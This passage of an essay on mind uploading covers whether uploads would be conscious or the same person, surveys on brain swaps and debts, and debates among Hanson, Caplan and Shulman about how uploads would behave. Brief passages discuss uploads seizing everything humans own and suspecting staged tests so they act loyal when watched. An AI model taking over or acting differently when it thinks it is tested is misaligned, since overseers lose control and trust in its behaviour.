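People who study the subject seem much less doubtful. Caviola and Brad Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. The median respondent put the chance that a computer could in principle have experiences at 90 percent. Respondents thought simulated brains were better candidates for having experiences than machine-learning systems. Caviola admits that experts who choose to study digital minds may be unusually open to the idea. The survey also asked about possibility rather than about a particular upload.

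One argument for this view resembles the last Emma story. Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips. Each chip sends the signals that the old neuron would have sent, so you behave the same throughout. If your experience disappeared, it must have either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded bit by bit. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron could end your experience, and just as hard to believe that you would sincerely insist a sunset looked as red as ever when you could hardly see any colour in it. So the chips probably preserve your experience.

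*Digital people*, an essay on this argument, points out that even if the argument works, it applies only to a system that does everything the original brain did. It isn't obvious that silicon neurons could do this, because some of the chemistry in living neurons may matter. The argument therefore supports consciousness in a faithful upload much more than in an LLM, which wasn't made by replacing the parts of a brain.

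### Whether you would survive

A conscious upload could still be a different person from the original. In *Should You Upload Your Mind?* (Gäb, 2023), the case for survival rests on two theories. According to the first, you are the same person as last year because of a continuous chain of memories, thoughts and character traits, whether or not you have the same body. According to the second, mental states are patterns of information processing, and different materials can carry the same pattern, just as ink, sound and Morse code can all carry the words "Roses are red". If both theories are right and the upload preserves your pattern, then the upload is you.

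The duplication objection is that this argument would make two different people the same person. Suppose a scan leaves Anna unharmed and a technician starts two uploads from it. Each has all of Anna's memories, so by this argument each is Anna. But if Upload A and Upload B are both Anna, they must be the same person as each other. They clearly aren't, since A can learn a secret that B doesn't know, and someone can delete B while A carries on. So a continuous chain of memories and traits can't be enough to make someone the same person.

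Defenders of survival have several replies. One is that you survive only if exactly one later person continues your mind. Anna would then survive if the scan destroyed her brain and produced a single upload, but she would be dead if the technician secretly started a second one in the next building. It seems odd that her survival could depend on the second upload when it changes nothing about the first.

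The philosopher Derek Parfit held instead that identity isn't what matters. If Anna cares about her memories, projects and affections continuing, either upload gives her that, and having two is hardly as bad as having none. Others say that a person can branch, so both uploads are continuations of the earlier Anna even though they are now different people. This view fits the case well, but it means that "the same person as" doesn't work like "equal to" in arithmetic, where two things equal to a third are equal to each other.

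Gäb doubts that any of this answers the question a dying person is asking. Gäb wants to know whether he will still be there to have the upload's experiences, and he could imagine having had different memories and a different character while still being himself. He calls what he cares about the minimal self, the quality that makes an experience his. If a cable made your brain mirror everything in his, you would see what he sees and feel what he feels, but you would each have your own experience of it. He thinks nobody knows whether this quality would carry over to a computer, because nobody knows what makes an experience someone's own.

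That is a fair description of our ignorance, which isn't limited to uploading. Gäb admits that he also doesn't know how his minimal self lasts from one day to the next. He says someone on their deathbed should probably upload, since they have nothing to lose. But they could lose something if the upload lived on in misery, whether or not the upload was them.

### What people say about their own upload

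Few researchers have directly asked the public whether an uploaded mind would be conscious or the same person. For *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024), 128 people spent about 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters, using clips from the television series *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. The stories included someone who survives as both the original and a copy.

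Most participants wanted to remain an original, but 28 percent would also accept surviving as a copy. Most were noticeably worried that an upload would not truly be them. When they imagined no longer being strictly human, they most often said they would have lost themselves. Most described the upload's life as a new chapter, and a minority saw it as a direct continuation of their own. Most still thought the upload's life would be worth living, and 38 percent said they would upload if their body was dying.

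The participants' top reason for uploading was to be there for loved ones. The worry that they would be just a copy or clone tied for third among 13 possible worries, behind mental abuse and life losing its meaning. Some people might therefore upload mainly for their family's sake, without being sure that the upload would be them.

Thornton and colleagues think these views fit the branching account best. The fit seems weaker than they suggest, given how few participants would accept being a copy. A "new chapter" could be the next part of the same person's life or the start of someone else's. The study also had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the clips influenced the answers, and *Soma* in particular portrays uploading unfavorably.

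### Brain swaps

The more carefully designed studies of identity usually involve transplants. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, asked 290 Americans to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brain of someone close to them with a stranger's. When the patient with the loved one's brain thought and acted as the loved one had, 76 percent said this patient was their real loved one. Only 6 percent chose the patient with the loved one's body, and 18 percent chose neither.

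Fewer people chose the patient with the loved one's brain when both patients had lost their memories (63 percent), and fewer still when both had lost their moral conscience (51 percent). In a second study of 288 people, however, the three figures were 65, 60 and 59 percent, and the differences were too small to be reliable. These studies are good evidence that people identify someone by the brain more than by the rest of the body, but the evidence that they think moral character matters most is mixed.

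People's answers about brain transplants don't show that they would think a person survives being uploaded to a computer, because a transplant moves the brain and the mind together. Someone who thinks a person goes wherever their memories and character go will give the same answer about a transplant as someone who thinks a person goes wherever their brain goes, but the two would disagree about an upload that leaves a dead brain behind. About six in ten people still thought the patient went with the brain after it had lost all its memories, which suggests that some of them care about the organ itself, though the patient's character had also survived.

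*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* gives further reason to doubt that people simply think a person goes wherever their mind goes. The study tested a puzzle from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If doctors move your brain, with your memories and personality, into a new body, it seems natural to say that you go with it. But if doctors are about to wipe your memories and personality and then give you painful injections, you will probably still dread the pain, which makes no sense if you can't survive losing them.

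The researchers gave versions of these stories to 733 people. In all eight versions, most said that they would survive or would feel the pain. Most said so even when the transplant failed and the brain in the new body had none of their memories, beliefs or personality, although fewer said they would survive in that case. In a follow-up with 1,109 others, most still said so when they were told that no stream of consciousness connected the person before the operation to the person after it.

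People may have a very undemanding idea of survival, or believe in a soul that doesn't depend on memories. But "Do you survive the procedure?" can also mean only whether the patient is alive, as it would in a hospital. An undemanding idea of survival also wouldn't necessarily lead people to think they would survive uploading, since a soul that can outlast all your memories could stay behind when a computer copies them.

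### Who pays the debts

The phrase "a different person" causes a similar problem. We say that a friend came back from a war a different person, but we still think he is the same individual. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued that many identity experiments measure this kind of change in what someone is like, rather than whether there is literally a new person.

One way to test whether people think someone is still the same person is to ask whether they still owe their debts. In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) had 289 people read about someone who takes out a loan, gets a speeding ticket and then needs new brain tissue after an accident. Participants were more inclined to see the patient as a different person if the patient had lost their moral conscience than if they had forgotten how to swim. But in both cases, 87 percent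 said that the patient still had to repay the loan and 92 percent that they had to pay the ticket, so most evidently thought that the borrower still existed.

The researchers then asked 1,500 US adults about a brain swap. In the scenario, a court fines John and sentences him to prison for cheating on his taxes. After a car crash, surgeons put John's brain in Adam's body and Adam's brain in John's body. Participants could divide each obligation or privilege between the two men, or give it to neither.

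| What participants had to assign | Entirely to John's brain in Adam's body | Entirely to John's body with Adam's brain |
|---|---|---|
| The fine | 35% | 26% |
| The prison sentence | 41% | 11% |
| Driving the car | 25% | 13% |
| Sleeping with the spouse | 26% | 21% |

These figures exclude people who misunderstood which man would have John's memories. People were much more inclined to send the man with John's mind to prison than the man with his body, but no answer in the table got a majority, and many people divided things between the two men.

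An earlier study provides little evidence about whether debts follow the body, although its result seemed to favour the body much more strongly. Half of those who thought a debt still stood would take all the money from the account linked to the borrower's original body. But that account had belonged to the borrower, Jane, before the operation, so someone who thought Jane now lived in another woman's body could still reasonably take the money from it.

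In a final study, Protzko and colleagues also asked where John was after the operation, when each patient was in a different recovery room. They took the question from the philosophers Weaver and Turri, and one possible answer was that John was in both rooms at once. Of 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers, 40 percent said that he was in the room with his old body, compared with 32 percent of 679 other people. Those who placed John with one patient also tended to make that patient pay John's fine, though the correlation was only moderate (about 0.45).

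After a brain swap, only one patient remembers being John. Uploading could produce several uploads that remember being John and cheating on his taxes, without any of them having his body. Someone who thinks that whoever has John's mind owes his debts would have to decide whether to divide the fine among the uploads or charge each one the full amount.

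## Predicting how uploaded people would behave

Someone who doubts that an upload is really John may still expect it to hold John's opinions and lose its temper over the same things. This expectation doesn't depend on whether the upload is conscious or is the same person. What people do depends on what happens in their brains and on their situation, so if the upload reproduces what would have happened in John's brain, it should act as John would have acted in the same situation.

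An accurate copy of John would include even the causes of his behaviour that psychologists haven't discovered. The analogy with humans is therefore strongest for uploads, as long as their circumstances are enough like ours.

### What a faithful copy needs

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap based on an Oxford workshop, describes the goal as software that behaves in essentially the same way as the original brain. Brains are noisy, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can grow into a large one. An upload could therefore act differently from the original person and still be faithful, as long as it stayed within the range of what that person might have done.

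An emulation could also have a human mind without having John's. Sandberg and Bostrom describe two kinds of emulation. One shows the full range of human behaviour and learning. The other resembles a particular brain more than any other and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. If someone emulated a pet in the second way, its owner should be able to recognise it. We might use general psychology to predict how the first kind would behave, but what John's friends know about him would be useful only if the emulation was specifically of him.

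The builders of an emulation would need to know the brain's parts, how they connect, and how each part responds to the others, but not how the brain produces jokes or grudges. This approach assumes that details below some level don't matter. A computer emulator, for example, can copy what happens to the bits and ignore the electric currents. Turbulent water has no such level, because its smallest swirls affect the largest. If brains are like this, whole brain emulation isn't feasible. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that a level of detail somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them would be enough.

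Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists still don't agree on what "good enough" means.

### Worms, flies and a speck of human brain

The most complete work is on *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long. Researchers have about ten complete maps of its nervous system, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that models with a simulated body and surroundings now reproduce some of its basic behaviours. But Davy Deng, another student interviewed by the McGovern Institute, says that nobody has emulated the activity of the worm's brain, and concludes that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information. Both claims can be true, because a model can reproduce the worm's movements without reproducing the activity of its neurons.

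Researchers have mapped the whole brain of the adult fruit fly, and models based on the map have successfully predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. Work on mammals is much less advanced. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. In a human sample of similar size, researchers have identified about 16,000 cells and fully checked 104 of them.

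Mapping is also easier than recording. Scientists can slice and photograph a dead brain for as long as they like, but they have to record activity while the animal is alive. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons, and are usually too slow to catch each time a neuron fires. Researchers rarely have both a map and recordings from the same animal, so they have difficulty checking whether a model behaves like the individual it came from. With a human brain, they would have to infer much of what the neurons do from their structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

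The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Until then, nobody can check predictions about uploaded people against their actual behavior.

### Hanson's method

The economist Robin Hanson thinks we can predict a good deal about how uploaded people would live. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumes that uploads, which he calls ems, are cheap to make and too complicated to redesign, so their psychology stays human. He then applies standard findings from economics and other sciences to their new circumstances.

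An upload can be copied along with everything it has learned, and it might run a thousand times faster than a human brain. Copying creates so many workers that wages fall close to the cost of running them. Most of the wages go to copies of the thousand or so most productive people scanned.

Hanson derives many details from this. Uploads would work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experienced. Most would have lived for 50 years or more, because he expects productivity to peak then. They would trust other copies of themselves more than we trust our families. They would also tend to be conscientious, religious and married, because he thinks people like that are more productive today.

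Hanson's most surprising prediction is that a typical uploaded worker would be extremely productive and wouldn't mind being ended after a short job. The argument goes back to *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), which uses the example of a contract lawyer deciding whether to let investors copy her.

Suppose running an upload costs $10 an hour and three lawyers are willing to be copied. Ann drafts one contract an hour, while Bea and Cleo each draft two. Ann and Bea insist that every copy gets an hour off for each hour it works. Cleo is happy for a copy of her to work for an hour and then stop running for good.

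| | Contracts per hour of work | Hours of running per hour of work | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 2 | $20 |
| Bea | 2 | 2 | $10 |
| Cleo | 2 | 1 | $5 |

While contracts sell for $30, investors can make money by copying any of the three. Each new copy adds to the supply of contracts and lowers the price. Ann's copies can't pay for their hardware once the price falls below $20, and Bea's can't once it falls below $10. Investors keep copying Cleo until the price is close to $5, and by then nearly every contract lawyer is a copy of Cleo. The saving in this example is close to Hanson's estimate that using short-lived copies cuts costs by a factor of two or three.

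Cleo might accept this because she doesn't think of it as dying. Hanson compares it to getting too drunk at a party to remember it. The copy loses an hour of experience, and other copies carry on with the rest of her memories. Many people would find this horrifying, but the argument requires only a few capable people who already feel as Cleo does, since investors can make as many copies of them as they like.

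The reasoning is sound if investors can copy freely. A law that limited copying, or required an income for every copy, could keep Ann and Bea in business. Cleo may also be wrong about herself, and a copy with two minutes left might beg to continue. People aren't always good at predicting how they will feel, but investors could find out by making such a copy.

Uploads could be copied, which would make them unusually easy to predict in one respect. Simulating another person's mind with one's own is unreliable because people differ, but one copy of an upload is a nearly perfect model of another. Hanson notes that uploads could roughly predict their own futures by watching older copies of themselves in the same job.

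Findings about the average person would be less useful for predicting how uploads behave if nearly all working uploads were copies of the same thousand people. That is about one person in eight million, and Hanson compares the people copied to Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. Psychology that is right about people in general could therefore be wrong about nearly every working upload, even if each were a perfect copy of someone.

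### Caplan's objection

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks this selection makes most of the book's predictions wrong. In his 2016 Econlib review, he says Hanson keeps arguing from how humans typically behave, even though Hanson also says employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain. According to Hanson's post *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan thinks at least 90 percent of Hanson's details would be wrong if employers did this and treated the copies as slaves.

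Caplan explained his reasoning in a later Econlib post (2016). He argued that humans would at first control which brains to copy and what situation the copies woke up in, and that without moral or legal barriers they would do whatever paid best. Caplan thinks the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that employers don't know exactly what each one can do. With uploads, they could find out by making a few dozen copies, threatening them with death and seeing how much they achieved. They could then demand the same from every other copy.

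He expects few moral barriers because, as he wrote on Econlib, he thinks people would treat uploads more like videogame characters than like animals. Public opinion surveys give this only limited support, since respondents on average thought digital humans had a fair capacity to suffer. But the respondents had nothing to gain by denying that capacity, as an employer of uploads might.

Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that uploads might be somewhat more submissive and hardworking than we are, but points out that people have varied in these traits before. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average, and we still use what we know about people today to understand those men. He also thinks threats of pain work mainly for routine physical jobs, and that employers who want workers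 to be creative, show initiative or persuade others mostly have to motivate them in other ways.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had a related worry, that employers would drug and edit uploads until they thought about nothing but work. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that much of what looks like wasted time is useful. Breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices problems that a focused one misses, and people who ignore office politics often lose out to those who don't. An employer who removed these habits might end up with a worse worker.

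This is a good reply to the idea that uploads would have no human personality, but it is less convincing about obedience. Someone can daydream, take breaks and have brilliant ideas while still doing whatever the boss says. With billions of people to choose from, employers could probably find a few who are both brilliant and obedient. Hanson himself wrote in 1994 that investors would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values".

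If Caplan is right that uploads would be very docile, we should predict their behavior from what we know about unusually obedient people. This is still an analogy with humans, though a different one from Hanson's.

Hanson thinks that docility makes little difference to most of his book, but it matters a great deal for whether uploads would be dangerous. Caplan imagines that each generation of uploads has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing everything humans own. If uploads are so fast that a hundred generations pass in a calendar year, the chance that this happens within the year is

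1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

Caplan uses this argument against Hanson's human-like uploads, though he expects real uploads to be too docile to be a serious threat. The calculation assumes that each generation is equally likely to rebel, regardless of what happened before. Hanson had argued that the chance of rebellion depends on how people treat uploads. He said that short people don't rise up and kill tall people partly because some of their best friends are tall, whereas groups that live apart fight more often. He therefore advised against treating uploads as property or segregating them.

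### Copies that act as one body

Both economists mostly discuss what individual uploads would want. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies of one person might act more like the cells of a body. He calls a group of related uploads a "superorganism" if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Such a group could save a copy of a worker at her sharpest, when she was rested and not yet bored. For each short job, it would start a copy from that saved state and delete that copy when the job was done. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity several times.

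Replacing copies often would also keep the group united. Copies start with the same values, but different experiences could gradually change them. If each copy runs only briefly, none has time to change much. A government could staff its whole police force this way. The officers would never become corrupt or disillusioned, so they would keep believing in their cause even if it was a bad one.

A superorganism could be frightening in a conflict. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its enemy with a surprise attack but would lose 90 percent of its own population when the enemy struck back. Ordinary people would see a 90 percent chance of dying, while a superorganism's members would see something close to a normal day's deletions, since the survivors could soon replace those who died. Human history would be a poor guide to how such a country would behave, because much of human caution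 comes from each person having only one life.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that constantly restarting workers throws away what they learn. If one copy becomes good at tax law and another at divorce, there may be no way to combine their skills, and a single copy that is fairly good at both could lose business to specialists. Ordinary contracts could also bring most of the benefits Shulman describes. Before being copied, an upload could agree that each copy would end when it could no longer pay for itself. Such an agreement requires much less than total devotion to a group.

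Uploads might not want to be so alike, either. Hanson says that identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grow up apart, and he expects someone with a million copies to try even harder to be different. The copies Shulman describes might not run long enough for this to matter, so his argument seems strongest for short jobs that need no new learning, such as guarding a door, and weaker for scientists or managers.

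### Where the analogy gets weaker

An inaccurate copy of a person's brain could behave unlike any human. Hanson expects that most early uploads would go mad or try to kill themselves because of errors in important details of the model, such as how hormones regulate emotions. If an error resembled a known brain injury, doctors could help predict what the upload would do, but some errors might combine changes that no injury or illness has caused.

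Even a perfect copy of the brain leaves out the rest of the body. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist interviewed by the McGovern Institute, says she is her body as much as her thoughts. Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly assume that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body. People get irritable when hungry and cautious when their hearts race. An upload without those signals might be calmer than the original, or badly disturbed by their absence.

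Editing uploaded minds would further weaken the analogy with human minds. Hanson expects about a thousand useful "tweaks", but thinks the brain's complexity would prevent larger changes. Employers might reduce uploads' interest in art, sex or having children. He expects the longest-lasting features to be those that people need for dealing with one another, and those we share with most other mammals. If he is right, predictions about friendship and anger should stay reliable for longer than predictions about hobbies.

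We also have no examples of very long lives, since no human has lived much past 120. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Hanson thinks minds become less flexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so uploads would have to retire after a few centuries of experience. He is extrapolating from human ageing, but some of the decline in old people comes from ageing cells, which an upload needn't have. In 1994 he also mentioned that very old uploads might go mad in some unknown way.

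Finally, an upload would know that it was an upload. It might fear that thieves would steal a copy of it and torture the copy. It might also suspect that an unusual situation was a staged test, and Hanson expects this suspicion to make uploads especially loyal in such situations. These are ordinary human reactions, so we can reasonably guess at them. But no human has had to live in circumstances this strange for long, so we can't check how well people would cope.

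### Imitations made from interviews

Nobody can copy a person's brain yet, but researchers can ask an LLM to imitate a particular person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave an LLM each transcript and asked it to answer questions as that person would.

On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, the imitations gave the person's own answer about 69 percent of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81 percent of their own answers. The imitations were therefore about 85 percent as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers (69 divided by 81).

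Imitations based only on facts such as age, sex and politics scored 0.71 on the same measure. The interviews helped, but much of the accuracy was available without them. The imitations also did worse at predicting what people did in economic games, scoring 0.66.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*. Each "digital twin" was an LLM given one person's answers to an earlier survey of about 500 questions. Across 19 new studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' answers averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did.

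A twin can be accurate even if it reflects little about its human in particular. If nine out of ten people say they would return a lost wallet, twins that always answer yes will be right 90 percent of the time, but they can't identify the person who says no. Correlation, unlike accuracy, measures whether the twins' answers differ in the same way people's answers do.

An interview also leaves out most of what causes someone's behaviour. Two people might both say they would return a lost wallet, one because she is honest and the other because he assumes somebody is watching. They could give the same answers throughout a two-hour interview and still act differently on an empty street. Faithful uploads of them would act differently too, even if neither person could have explained why. A twin can reproduce the difference only if it shows up in the transcript. Otherwise, the LLM's prediction has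 to rely on what similar people usually say.

Twins may be good enough for questions much like those in the interview, and unlike uploads, they already exist. They would be much less useful for choosing whom to upload. If Cleo told an interviewer that she wouldn't mind her copies being deleted, her twin would probably say the same, but an investor still wouldn't know how a copy of Cleo would react when it was about to be deleted.
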